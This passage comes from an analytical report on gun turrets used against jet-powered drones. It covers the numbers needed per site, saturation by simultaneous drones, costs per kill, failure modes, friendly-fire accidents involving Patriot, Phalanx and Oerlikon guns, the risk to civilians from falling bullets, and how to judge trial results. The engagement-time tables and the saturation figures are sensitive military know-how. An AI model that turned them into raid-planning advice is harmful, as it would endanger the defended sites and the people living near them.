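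With four turrets, a site can group them beside the substation or place them 500 m out on four sides. Grouped turrets have a combined 36 seconds of firing time against one jet drone. Spreading them out reduces this to about 34 seconds, but the nearest turret can open fire when the drone is 1,500 m from the substation instead of 1,000 m. It also makes one blocked view or one explosion less likely to affect them all.

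Guarding a route takes fewer guns than guarding an area. If turrets stand 1.6 km apart in a line, every drone that crosses the line passes within 800 m of a gun, so seven turrets can cover about 11 km. Most of the shots would be at crossing targets, which need the largest lead, and the line is useless once the drones take another route. Sky Sentinel's trailer lets crews move it when routes change, and Ukrainian forces have also mounted one on a military vehicle.

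### Drones that arrive together

Suppose a turret needs 1 second to turn to a drone, 2 seconds to fire a burst, 1 second for the last bullets to arrive and 1 second to see the result. Each engagement takes 5 seconds if the software has identified the drones and an operator has approved them as targets beforehand. If both steps have to wait until the gun is free, they add 2 seconds each, for a total of 9. The number of drones that one turret can fire at is the time they are in range divided by the time per engagement, rounded down.

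| Drone speed | Time in range | Identified and approved beforehand | Identified and approved one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h | 19 s | 3 | 2 |
| 400 km/h | 9 s | 1 | 1, with no time to spare |
| 600 km/h | 6 s | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 km/h (dive) | 3.6 s | 0 | 0 |

If each burst has a 50% chance of stopping a jet drone, a turret that uses its 9 seconds to fire two bursts at the same drone has a 75% chance. Two turrets have a 94% chance if their errors are independent, which they are not if both follow the same bad radar track. On these assumptions, defending a site against five jet drones that arrive together takes ten turrets, all within range of the site, and the chance of stopping all five is still only 72%. A city with 30 turrets could protect three sites to this standard.

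If the same five drones arrived 10 seconds apart, two turrets could deal with them in turn. The number of turrets a site needs therefore depends much less on the size of the raid than on how many drones reach the site within about 10 seconds. A buyer should ask the local air force for that number before asking a supplier for a quote.

A site with several turrets also needs a person or a program to divide the targets among them. If two turrets each choose one of two drones at random, they choose the same one half the time. When there are too many drones to stop, someone or something must also decide which to let through. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes a simulation in which four weapons defend three zones, worth 2, 5 and 10 points, against a swarm of 50 drones. It scores each method of choosing targets by the damage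 to the zones, so a method that shoots down fewer drones can still score better. The simulated space is only 200 m across, far too small for jet drones, but the commander of a real site also has to assign such values.

### Ammunition and reloading

Sky Sentinel's ammunition load is not public. With 400 rounds, a heavy machine gun could fire 24 two-second bursts, enough for 12 drones at two bursts each. A 100-round box would be enough for three drones.

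Ammunition therefore matters little when five drones arrive together but a great deal when a raid lasts all night. If reloading takes 3 minutes, a site with one turret has no working gun while a jet drone flies 20 km. With two turrets, one can fire while the other reloads. Better aim also makes the ammunition last longer, and Δημητρίου lists fewer rounds per target among the benefits of linking the gun to precise sensors.

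### Turrets among the other layers

No single weapon stops jet drones, and Ukraine combines aircraft, turrets and interceptor drones against them, according to *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (Mukhina, 2026). Each layer does something a short-range gun cannot.

| Layer | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-to-air missiles | Range of tens of kilometres, and some can stop ballistic missiles | Price and supply |
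| Fighter aircraft | Can go wherever the raid goes and shoot over open country | Few aircraft and pilots |
| Interceptor drones | Can chase a drone for kilometres, above the reach of a machine gun | Most are too slow for jets |
| Jamming | Can affect many drones at once and fires no bullets | No effect on drones that use neither radio nor satellite signals |
| Mobile gun crews | Can move quickly and work without a radar link | Little time to aim at a jet |
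| Gepard and Skynex 35 mm cannon | Range of about 4 km, which covers 16 times the area of a 1 km turret | Higher price and few guns |
| Netting and hardened walls | Work all the time and need no warning | Protect only small areas |

Khrapchynskyi told NV that Skynex and Gepard have been exceptionally effective, even against jet-powered Shaheds. Interceptor drones have had more trouble. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Combat shows speed alone can’t catch Russia’s jet-powered drones* that eight Ukrainian makers said last winter their interceptors were ready, but combat showed that speed alone cannot catch a jet drone.

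*Closing the Defense Gap Against Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Leal, 2025), a master's thesis, compares a jammer with two missiles and a laser and rates the jammer best. The jammer had the lowest cost per engagement and was the easiest to issue widely. The comparison includes no gun and covers only small drones, many of which still depend on radio.

The outer layers also determine whether the turrets are saturated. If 20 jet drones approach a site together and the outer layers stop 15, ten turrets have a fair chance against the remaining five. If the outer layers stop none, the turrets can fire at only half of the drones. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American think tank for air power, calls point defence "necessary but insufficient" for this reason among others, and wants airborne sensors and weapons backed up by hardening, dispersal, netting and decoys. The cheapest of these measures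 can be an alternative to a turret. A protective mesh structure suits a hangar or a transformer well, and CBO estimates that one costs less than $400,000, which is below the price of three Sky Sentinels.

### The price of a turret and the cost of a kill

A Sky Sentinel turret costs $150,000, about as much as one jet drone, but it is reusable. The Coyote, a single-use American counter-drone missile, costs about $125,000, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *CNAS Report Calls for Urgent Investment in Counter-Drone Defenses*.

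Kabachynskyi's claim that 10 to 30 turrets cost less than a single interceptor missile from many traditional systems goes too far. Ten cost $1.5 million, less than a $4 million Patriot missile, but 30 cost $4.5 million. The Patriot can also stop ballistic missiles, for which there is no cheap defence, as Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* argues.

The price also leaves out most of the cost of running a turret. CBO's estimates for an American base give an idea of the rest, although they cover a system without guns. A mix of radars, jammers and interceptors for a base 5 miles square costs $74 million to buy and install and $5 million a year to support, or about 7% of the purchase price. The equipment lasts four or five years. Adding a company of 66 soldiers to operate it around the clock would cost the Army another $6.6 million a year, or $100,000 a soldier.

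The same method works for one turret. This estimate assumes that the turret and radar last four years, that ten turrets share a $2 million radar, that yearly support costs 7% of the purchase price of the turret and its share of the radar, and that one operator is on duty in each of three shifts. The turret then costs $37,500 a year, its share of the radar $50,000 and support $24,500. The three operators cost $60,000 a year at $20,000 each, or $300,000 at CBO's American rate. The total is $172,000 or $412,000 a year, excluding ammunition. Ammunition adds only $1,000 per drone shot down, at 200 rounds per drone and $5 a round.

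| Drones shot down in a year | Cost per drone, operators at $20,000 | Cost per drone, operators at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $173,000 | $413,000 |
| 5 | $35,000 | $83,000 |
| 20 | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| 50 | $4,000 | $9,000 |

The cost per kill depends mainly on how many drones come within range. Turrets over Kyiv shot down dozens of drones in a month, according to defence ministry figures (Vivdych, 2026, *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*), so the busiest probably belong near the bottom of the table. A turret at an American base with one hostile drone a year belongs at the top. Putting one operator in charge of several turrets would cut the cost more than any discount on the gun, but it would make the operator the bottleneck in a large raid.

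A turret can be worth buying even if its cost per kill is high. Navies kept buying the Phalanx through its 26 years without a combat intercept because a ship is worth far more than the gun. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* argues for comparing the cost of a defence with the value of what it protects, and also warns about cheap guns. When the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against an anti-ship missile in the Red Sea, the rounds probably cost less than the missile, but the missile had come within a mile of a ship worth about $2 billion.

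If one hit on a substation causes $5 million of damage, three turrets with the cheaper operators, which cost about $520,000 a year, pay for themselves by preventing one such hit every ten years. They may also save missiles for other targets. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, points out that jet drones threaten the cheap layers that keep missile defence affordable. A gun that can stop jet drones restores some of that saving.

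The hits a turret prevents are easier to count than those a long-range missile prevents. A drone shot down 100 km from a city might otherwise have missed, crashed or been stopped by another defence. Most drones that a turret shoots down a few hundred metres from a substation would have hit something, because they had already got past every other defence.

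## How turrets fail and whom they endanger

Three turrets protect a substation only if they work during a raid. A jammed gun is obvious at once, but a turret whose sensor can't detect drones looks the same as a working turret when no drones are around.

### Failures from detection to the kill

| Failure | Common causes | What the operator sees | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing detected | Dirty lens, radar fault, blocked view | An empty screen, perhaps while a neighbouring site reports drones | Regular test flights, a second type of sensor |
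| Wrong object followed | Bird, friendly aircraft or falling debris near the target | A distance or speed that does not fit the radar track | Drop the track and return to the radar cue |
| Track lost | Cloud, smoke from the gun, trees | A symbol that vanishes, then returns with a new number | Zoom out, search again, ask for a new approval |
| Gun late | Old data, slow mount | Rounds pass behind the drone whichever way it flies | Correct the clocks, start preparation earlier |
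| Gun misaligned | Loose mount, wrong north setting | Rounds pass on the same side whichever way the drone flies | Tighten the mount and align it again |
| Stoppage | Jammed belt, faulty round, empty magazine | The gun falls silent with the drone still in view | Reload or clear the gun, hand the target to another turret |
| Target hit but still flying | Bullets through the wing, not the engine or warhead | Smoke or loose pieces, but an unchanged track | Fire again until the drone falls |

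Crews can take days to discover that a turret has stopped detecting drones. If a sensor fails at a random moment and the crew checks it once a day, the failure goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. With a weekly check, the average is three and a half days. A short flight by a friendly drone tests the radar, data link, camera and mount together, which a green light on a control panel does not.

The more rounds a gun fires, the more likely it is to have a stoppage. If a heavy machine gun stops once every 2,000 rounds on average, a 17-round burst has less than a 1% chance of a stoppage, but a night with 400 rounds has an 18% chance. Some mounts can work the bolt by remote control to clear a stoppage. Otherwise, someone has to cut power to the mount and the trigger before going to the gun, because it may still hold a live round.

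It is hard to tell in the few seconds available whether a damaged drone is still flying. One that has stopped flying drops about 5 m in the first second. At 800 m, that is some 60 pixels for a camera with 0.1 milliradian pixels, which software can easily detect. But a drone in its final dive also loses height, so the operator has to look for tumbling or a change of course instead.

### Heat, recoil, ice and lost power

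A gun firing a two-second burst every five seconds uses about 200 rounds a minute, but an M2 can sustain only about 40. A hot barrel scatters its rounds more widely and wears faster, and a worn barrel fires slower bullets, which pass behind a crossing drone. Heat can also set off a round left in the chamber after the gun stops firing, so the turret has to keep pointing in a safe direction after a long burst, even when it has no target.

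Recoil gradually loosens a turret's bolts. The first sign is often a group of rounds that lands a little further to one side each week. Mechanics commonly paint a line across each bolt and the metal beside it so they can see at a glance whether the bolt has turned.

Dust, insects, condensation and ice on a lens make the camera miss more drones without triggering any alarm. Heated windows and wipers help. A crew can measure the remaining loss of image quality by comparing a current picture of a distant chimney with one taken through a clean lens on a clear day.

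A turret powered by the substation it guards can lose power at the first hit, so it needs a battery or generator that lasts through a raid. It also depends on the rest of the system. If the radar, data link, power supply, operator station and turret each work 98% of the time and fail independently, all five work together only 90% of the time, which leaves the turret out of action for more than two hours a day. A supplier's accurate figure for one part therefore overstates how often the whole system works.

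A software update can change which objects the turret recognises, reset its alignment or restore an old map of the directions in which it must not fire. A careful crew updates one turret first, replays recorded attacks through the new version and checks the gun's limits by moving the real mount.

Putting off an update can be worse. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track a Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. A 1992 US audit, quoted in The Register (2004), attributes the failure to a software problem in the weapons control computer. A tiny timekeeping error grew the longer the computer ran. After about 100 hours the clock was off by a third of a second, in which a Scud flies more than half a kilometre, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error. The corrected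 software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

### How often a turret is ready

The *mean time between failures* is total operating time divided by the number of failures. If ten turrets run for 30 days, they log 7,200 hours, and 36 failures in that time give a mean of 200 hours. *Availability* is the share of the time that a turret is fit to fire:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

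Repair time includes waiting for parts and for a technician. If failures come at random, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−T ÷ M), where M is the mean time between failures.

| Mean time between failures | Mean repair time | Availability | Chance of a 10-hour night without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 h | 8 h | 96% | 95% |
| 200 h | 48 h | 81% | 95% |
| 9 h | 2 h | 82% | 33% |

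A turret that waits two days for parts can have the same availability as one that breaks down every nine hours. Keeping spares on site removes the long wait, but frequent breakdowns call for a better design.

The nine-hour figure comes from CROWS-J, a new remotely operated mount with an antitank missile, fitted to the US Army's Stryker armoured vehicle. In an operational test, it had a 7% chance of completing a 24-hour mission without an essential failure, Inside Defense reports, which works out at about one failure every nine hours. The result shows how badly a modern remote mount can perform after an army has accepted it, but it doesn't predict how often a counter-drone turret would fail, because a missile mount on a vehicle differs from a gun on a trailer.

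That number almost did not become public. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees realistic trials of new weapons, left it out of an annual report because officials had marked the details as controlled information. A year later, DOT&E was still telling the Army to use a failure review board to find the cause of the faults.

Figures for gun-based air defence are even scarcer. M-SHORAD is a Stryker with a 30 mm gun and missiles for use against drones, helicopters and aircraft. DOT&E's *Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (M-SHORAD) Increment 1* lists "several challenges" to its suitability, which covers reliability and maintenance, but the details are in a classified report. The Army had already fielded a platoon. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an entry for the laser-armed version but none for the gun version. DOT&E's *Stryker Family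 of Vehicles (FoV)* also refers readers to a separate report for the Stryker's unmanned 30 mm turret, which the Army tested in 2024.

The Stryker Mobile Gun System, an older vehicle with an unmanned turret, has a fuller public record. It carried a 105 mm gun for ground targets. In its operational test the vehicle drove 1,580 miles between serious breakdowns, well above the required 1,000, but the turret equipment fired only 53 rounds between serious breakdowns, short of the required 81. By 2013 the Army had dealt with 22 of the 23 deficiencies reported to Congress in 2008, according to DOT&E, some by repairs and others by changing how crews used the vehicle. One of the last was a faulty low-ammunition sensor on the machine gun.

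A buyer who cannot get such figures can measure them. If a turret runs for T hours without a failure, the buyer can be 90% confident that its mean time between failures is at least T ÷ 2.3. Demonstrating a mean of 200 hours therefore takes 460 hours without a failure, or 19 days for one turret. Ten turrets would reach 460 hours in two days, but so short a trial would miss failures caused by slow wear. Hours when the gun is idle also reveal almost nothing about its reliability.

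### The South African gun accident

On 12 October 2007 a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the South African army's training centre in Lohatla. According to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), eight twin-barrelled Oerlikon guns stood 20 m apart in a line, facing north, and technicians had just repaired one of them. When that gun fired, its mount swung 90 degrees to the left, pointing the barrels along the line of guns.

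Accounts of the burst differ widely. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described hundreds of shells and two empty magazines. The defence minister later told parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. A gun of this type fires eight shells in about half a second, so the two seconds may include the gun's swing. On any of the official figures, nobody had time to intervene.

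The army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical fault, a broken connection between the lever that selects hand operation and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that a pin had failed on a similar gun abroad but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police ruled out software and human negligence.

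Richard Young, who ran a South African defence electronics company, disputed this. He thought the end-stops, physical blocks that keep a gun within a set arc, were missing. In an earlier interview with ITWeb, he said he had seen a gun run out of control several times during trials and had been told that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control of this model.

The sheared pins found on other guns are strong physical evidence for the board's explanation. But they do not resolve Young's point about the end-stops, because a broken pin would explain why the gun swung but not why it swung so far, which a missing end-stop would explain.

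After one accident, the army stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to the parliamentary record that People's Assembly publishes. The board wanted a safer design and a new acceptance test before the guns returned to normal use.

### The aircraft that towed the target

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri used its Phalanx gun to shoot down an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target. The ship's crew were meant to identify the jet first and then engage the target behind it, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, but the gun locked onto the jet. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

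The day after a Japanese Phalanx shot down a U.S. aircraft in 1996, The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* reported that a Japanese navy official had suggested a mechanical problem. TWZ writes that the cause turned out to be human error. Software classification played little part, since a Phalanx of that period could not tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The camera that the U.S. Navy added in 1999 lets the crew see what the gun is aiming at.

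The length of the tow cable remains in dispute. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles (4 km) behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official put it 100 m behind. From a ship 2 km away, 100 m spans about 3 degrees, so a small lapse could have put the gun on the jet instead of the target. With 4 km of cable, the crew would have had to engage in the wrong part of the sky. The two versions imply different mistakes, and a range officer setting rules for towed targets needs to know which one happened.

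### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Those incidents made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists causes of all three kinds:

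- **Equipment.** The Tornado's transponder did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The Patriot battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.
- **Software.** The computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered every such missile in the world, not just those that Iraq might have.
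- **Procedure.** The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and planners had routed aircraft without allowing for where the batteries stood. Training had taught Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, so enforcing the rules more strictly would not have saved the Tornado.

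After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would check again before anything fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered the launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

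An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, calls that hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley has a personal stake, but the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and asked for more operator control. The panel cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. For a turret, the lesson is that moving the gun from standby to ready must never count as permission to fire.

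The panel also pointed to the large number of friendly flights. About 41,000 coalition sorties and 60 Patriot units created millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The same calculation applies to turrets in a city. If 20 friendly interceptors pass each of 20 turrets on 200 nights a year, there are 80,000 chances for a mistake, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean eight wrong engagements a year.

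### A recent shootdown at sea

The US Navy repeated the mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. The Navy released its investigation findings about a year later, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

The ship's identification systems had been failing an average of 11 times a day, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems as well. The **procedure** for reporting these **equipment** faults and limits failed too, so the people deciding whether to fire trusted displays that were less accurate than they assumed. The crew made the mistake, and the published account puts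 less weight on **software** classification than the Patriot inquiries did.

Public accident records for the new counter-drone turrets are scarce. Ukraine also bans filming air defences in action, which makes independent evidence harder to find.

### People under the line of fire

Most bullets that a turret fires over a city come down in or near it. Kyiv's turrets shot down dozens of drones in a month. If they shot down 30 and fired 200 rounds at each, they fired 6,000 bullets. A heavy machine-gun bullet weighs about 42 grams and may fall at around 100 metres a second, which gives it 210 joules of energy. Armies commonly treat 80 joules as enough to cause a dangerous injury.

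Shelter greatly reduces the number of people hit by falling bullets, as a rough estimate for Kyiv shows. The city has about 3,600 people per square kilometre. If one in ten is outdoors during raids, each presenting 0.3 square metres to a falling bullet, 6,000 bullets a month would hit about eight people a year. If only one in a hundred is outdoors, they would hit fewer than one a year. The estimate assumes that the bullets fall evenly across the city, and it leaves out people behind windows or under thin roofs.

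In early October 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser on defence technology, warned Kyiv residents to keep away from windows during alerts because bullets that miss fall back to the ground, according to ForUA's *У Києві вже працюють автоматичні турелі* (2026).

In response, Khrapchynskyi, who was not speaking for the air force, told NV that people should avoid windows in any raid, whatever weapon is firing, because wreckage always falls and a drone's warhead can explode at window height on its way down. He advised residents to follow the "two-wall rule" by keeping two walls between themselves and the outside. He added that the turrets fire only into the air at moving targets, not towards apartments.

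Khrapchynskyi is right about wreckage, but his reply does not address Beskrestnov's point about bullets. Firing "into the air" can mean firing almost level. When a drone is 800 m away at a height of 100 m, the barrel points only 7 degrees above the horizon, and a bullet that misses flies on for kilometres.

Wreckage also keeps moving forward as it falls. A jet drone that loses power 100 m up takes about 4.5 seconds to reach the ground, and at 400 km/h it can travel up to 500 m in that time. If a turret beside a substation first hits the drone 390 m away, as in the earlier time budget, the warhead may still land on the substation. The people most at risk live under the last few hundred metres of the drone's path. Shooting the drone down further out moves the danger to another street, or removes most of it if the drone falls in a river or field.

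### What the safeguards cost

An elevation limit on all fire, not only automatic fire, protects nearby buildings and people on the ground. It does little to protect people several kilometres away, where shots fired at high angles also land. The table shows how much firing time remains against a jet drone that flies level at 400 km/h straight towards a turret with a range of 1 km.

| Drone's height | No limit | 5-degree limit | 10-degree limit | 20-degree limit |
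|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 9 s | 5.1 s | 2.6 s | 1.2 s |
| 100 m | 9 s | 9 s | 5.1 s | 2.5 s |
| 300 m | 8.6 s | 8.6 s | 8.6 s | 7.4 s |

A turret that cannot fire below 20 degrees of elevation is almost useless against low drones. Moving it to a roof for a better view makes the problem worse, because drones then appear at a lower angle, so the crew has to work out the limit again.

**No-fire sectors** have to be wider than the places they protect. A hospital 300 m wide and 3 km away takes up about 6 degrees, and adding 2 degrees on each side for pointing errors and slack brings the sector to 10. Six such sectors would block a sixth of the circle at low angles. The crew has to re-enter the sectors whenever a trailer moves, since an error of 5 degrees in the north setting would put half the hospital outside its protected sector. A turret loses less coverage when its usual line of fire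 crosses water or open ground than when it needs sectors around everything in a built-up area.

A software limit on where a turret can point works only while the computer controls the mount. Physical end-stops work even after a gearbox breaks, but they prevent the turret from turning a full circle, so it either has a permanent blind arc or must swing the long way round to follow a drone across the stops. A turret can keep its full rotation if a sensor measures where the barrel points and cuts the trigger when that differs from the commanded direction. The sensor has to be independent of the motor and gearbox, or the same fault may disable both it and the drive.

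**Self-destructing rounds** explode after a set time, so that small fragments come down instead of a live shell. The set time also limits the gun's range. If 1% of rounds fail to explode, every 300 that miss leave about three live shells on the ground. Ordinary machine-gun bullets don't self-destruct, so a turret like Sky Sentinel would need a larger gun to use such rounds, with a heavier mount, more expensive ammunition and usually fewer rounds on board.

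## What tests and combat records show

Manufacturers and armies announce how many drones their turrets shoot down but seldom how many they miss, and calculating a kill probability requires both numbers. Testers can supply both because they know how many drones they flew. Combat records are usually incomplete, but only combat shows how a turret performs against an enemy who picks the time and the route.

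### What a fair trial has to state

The same turret can look excellent or useless depending on how the testers set up the trial.

| Condition | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Slow fixed-wing drone, 2.5 m span | Jet drone, or an FPV drone 0.3 m across |
| Speed | 100 km/h | 400 km/h or more |
| Path | Straight at the gun | Crossing, turning or diving |
| Background | Clear sky | Trees, buildings or low cloud |
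| Warning | Crew knows the minute and the direction | Any time in a long shift, from any side |
| Rounds fired | As many as it takes | A limit that the testers set beforehand |

If a supplier leaves out one of these conditions, a buyer should assume the easy version.

The supplier also has to count every attempt, because the success rate depends on which drones are counted. Suppose 20 drones fly through a turret's range, and the turret detects 16, fires at 12 and brings down 8. The supplier can truthfully report that the turret stopped 67% of the drones it engaged, but the owner of a substation needs to know that 60% of all the drones got past.

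Testers sometimes have a good reason to discard a run, such as when the target drone breaks down before it comes within range, but they need to write the rule for doing so before the first flight. If a turret stops 9 drones in 13 runs and the testers then discard three misses because of sun glare, its success rate rises from 69% to 90%. They also need to define a kill in advance, because a drone can take a hit and keep flying.

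A trial is more useful if it compares the turret with something simpler. *The Army turns to an old standby to take down drones* (Terrill, 2026) reports that American soldiers fired shotguns at drones to create a control group for counter-drone technology. If a soldier with a shotgun stopped 5 of 10 quadcopters and a turret stopped 9, the buyer would have some idea of what the turret adds.

### What ten runs can prove

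Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a turret's success rate. Nine successes suggest a rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to over 99%. In ten runs, a turret with a true rate of 55% would still succeed nine or ten times about 2% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99.7% would fail at least once about 3% of the time. The interval excludes only the rates at which a result that high or that low would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

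| Result | Success rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 100% | 59–100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55–99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82–95% |

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. If the soldier and the turret each faced 10 drones, were equally good at stopping them and stopped 14 in total, chance alone would produce a split of 9 to 5 or wider about one time in seven.

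These ranges assume that the runs are independent, but runs on the same day seldom are, because they share the weather, sensor alignment and crew. If testers make m runs a day and same-day results have a correlation of r, then n runs give about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent runs. With a correlation of 0.3, fifty runs are equivalent to about 14 independent runs at ten a day, or about 23 at five a day. Spreading a trial over more days costs less than buying more targets.

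Testers can also check a turret's aim without firing. They fly a fast drone that records its own position, let the turret track it with the gun unloaded, and compare where the barrel pointed with where it should have pointed. The drone survives, so they can repeat the test in other weather and on other flight paths. A smaller number of live firings then shows whether the bullets go where calculated and whether hits bring the drone down.

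Dangerous errors, such as aiming at a friendly aircraft, need far more trials because they should be rare. If the true error rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no errors in 300 trials. So 300 trials without an error show only that the rate is probably below 1%. In general, n trials without an error give a probable upper limit of about 3 ÷ n. A single error in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

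In a city where friendly interceptors pass the turrets 80,000 times a year, a 1% rate of wrong engagements would mean 800 a year, which is far too many. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a wrong engagement. Only recorded sensor data can supply that many trials, and replaying it tests the software but not the mount, the clocks or the crew.

### Common test methods

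In 2023 Geert De Cubber, head of a robotics unit at Belgium's military academy, told Janes that several companies claimed their detectors caught 90% or 95% of drones, although no standard test existed. "So, these performance claims are worthless," he said. He was discussing a trial in Courageous, a European project that set out to write such a test.

The project's method appeared in October 2024 as CWA 18150. CEN-CENELEC's *New CWA for monitoring the misuse of drones* (2024) recommends it to police forces and to industries that have to protect the air above their sites. *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes standard scenarios, such as a prison, an airport or a border, in which testers measure how well a system detects, tracks and identifies drones. CWA 18150 is a workshop agreement, which the interested parties draft and approve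 among themselves, so it carries less weight than a full European standard. A buyer can use it to test a turret's radar and cameras, but it doesn't measure whether the gun hits drones.

On 10 March 2026, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, adopted testing guidelines for counter-drone technology in general. Every evaluation must now record the same core performance data, according to ExecutiveGov's *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech*. At first only a summary was public (DefenseScoop, 2026), but the task force later released the full unclassified text, as announced in the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria*.

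Testers first applied the guidelines at Project Flytrap 5.0, a 2026 exercise in Lithuania with more than 20 counter-drone systems, according to the Department of War (2026). With shared measurements, testers can compare systems and combine results from several exercises, which addresses the problem of small trials. A government buyer should ask the task force for each system's scores.

### Published firing trials

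Most published results for turrets come from their manufacturers. Allen Control Systems makes Bullfrog, the American turret that the Marine Corps chose in July 2026. In August 2024 the company fired it at drones every day of a Pentagon technology event at Camp Atterbury, Indiana. The Defense Post's *Texas Startup Demos Anti-Drone Gun* reports that it "consistently" defeated single drones and groups. The company's own account in Defense and Munitions mentions "several" successful multi-drone engagements "at distance". These descriptions are too vague to calculate a success rate, and "at distance" could mean 100 m or 800 m.

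At Project Convergence, an Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in February and March 2025, Bullfrog brought down all seven drones that came within range during one scenario, according to Allen Control Systems. An Army captain judged each kill, which makes this the most credible of the company's published results. If the engagements were independent, seven out of seven would suggest a true success rate above about 59%. They probably were not, since all seven drones flew in the same scenario.

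The company's release does not give the type, speed or distance of the drones, the number of rounds fired, or how many drones took part but never came within range. A drone that got past the turret just out of range would therefore not count as a failure. The company expects the exercise to help it improve durability, low-light performance and target-switching speed, so the turret probably had some trouble with each.

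Companies also choose which events to announce. A turret that stops 70% of drones has only an 8% chance of stopping seven in a row. If its maker took it to ten events with seven drones each, it would have a 58% chance of stopping all seven at one or more of them. Nothing suggests that Allen Control Systems announced only its best result, but a buyer should ask for the results of every event the turret attended.

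A manufacturer's cost per kill can imply a claim about accuracy. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*, quotes the company's figure of "a cost-per-kill as low as $10" for the 7.62 mm version. If a round costs about a dollar, that means ten rounds per drone. However, "as low as" describes the best engagement and leaves out the bursts that missed. The makers of Edda, the small shotgun turret, quote a cost starting at $7 per target in Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms*. The chief executive of 9 Mothers, one of the two companies behind Edda, told Shephard that the turret had completed "a large number" of tests, but could not disclose details.

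Trials by soldiers would be better evidence than demonstrations by company staff. Barth gives no count for the US Army's moving-vehicle trial in April 2026. A bigger test was due in October. Roaten, in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles*, reports that the Army paid $1.5 million to fit Bullfrog to at least two types of combat vehicle, and that the company's chief executive expected a "big" live test with soldiers of the 1st Cavalry. The results do not appear to be public.

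### Ukrainian kills since 2025

Sky Sentinel first shot down drones in the spring of 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* relays a 28 May report that a prototype had shot down four Shaheds. In June an air defence commander told Business Insider that the total was at least six, according to DroneXL (2025). Both figures could be right, as the prototype may have shot down two more drones in between. Neither account gives the number of drones the prototype fired at.

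The Forbes account and Kabachynskyi's article both describe the turret as working without human intervention, but DroneXL reports that a person must authorise the shot. If so, the early kills were made in human-confirmed mode.

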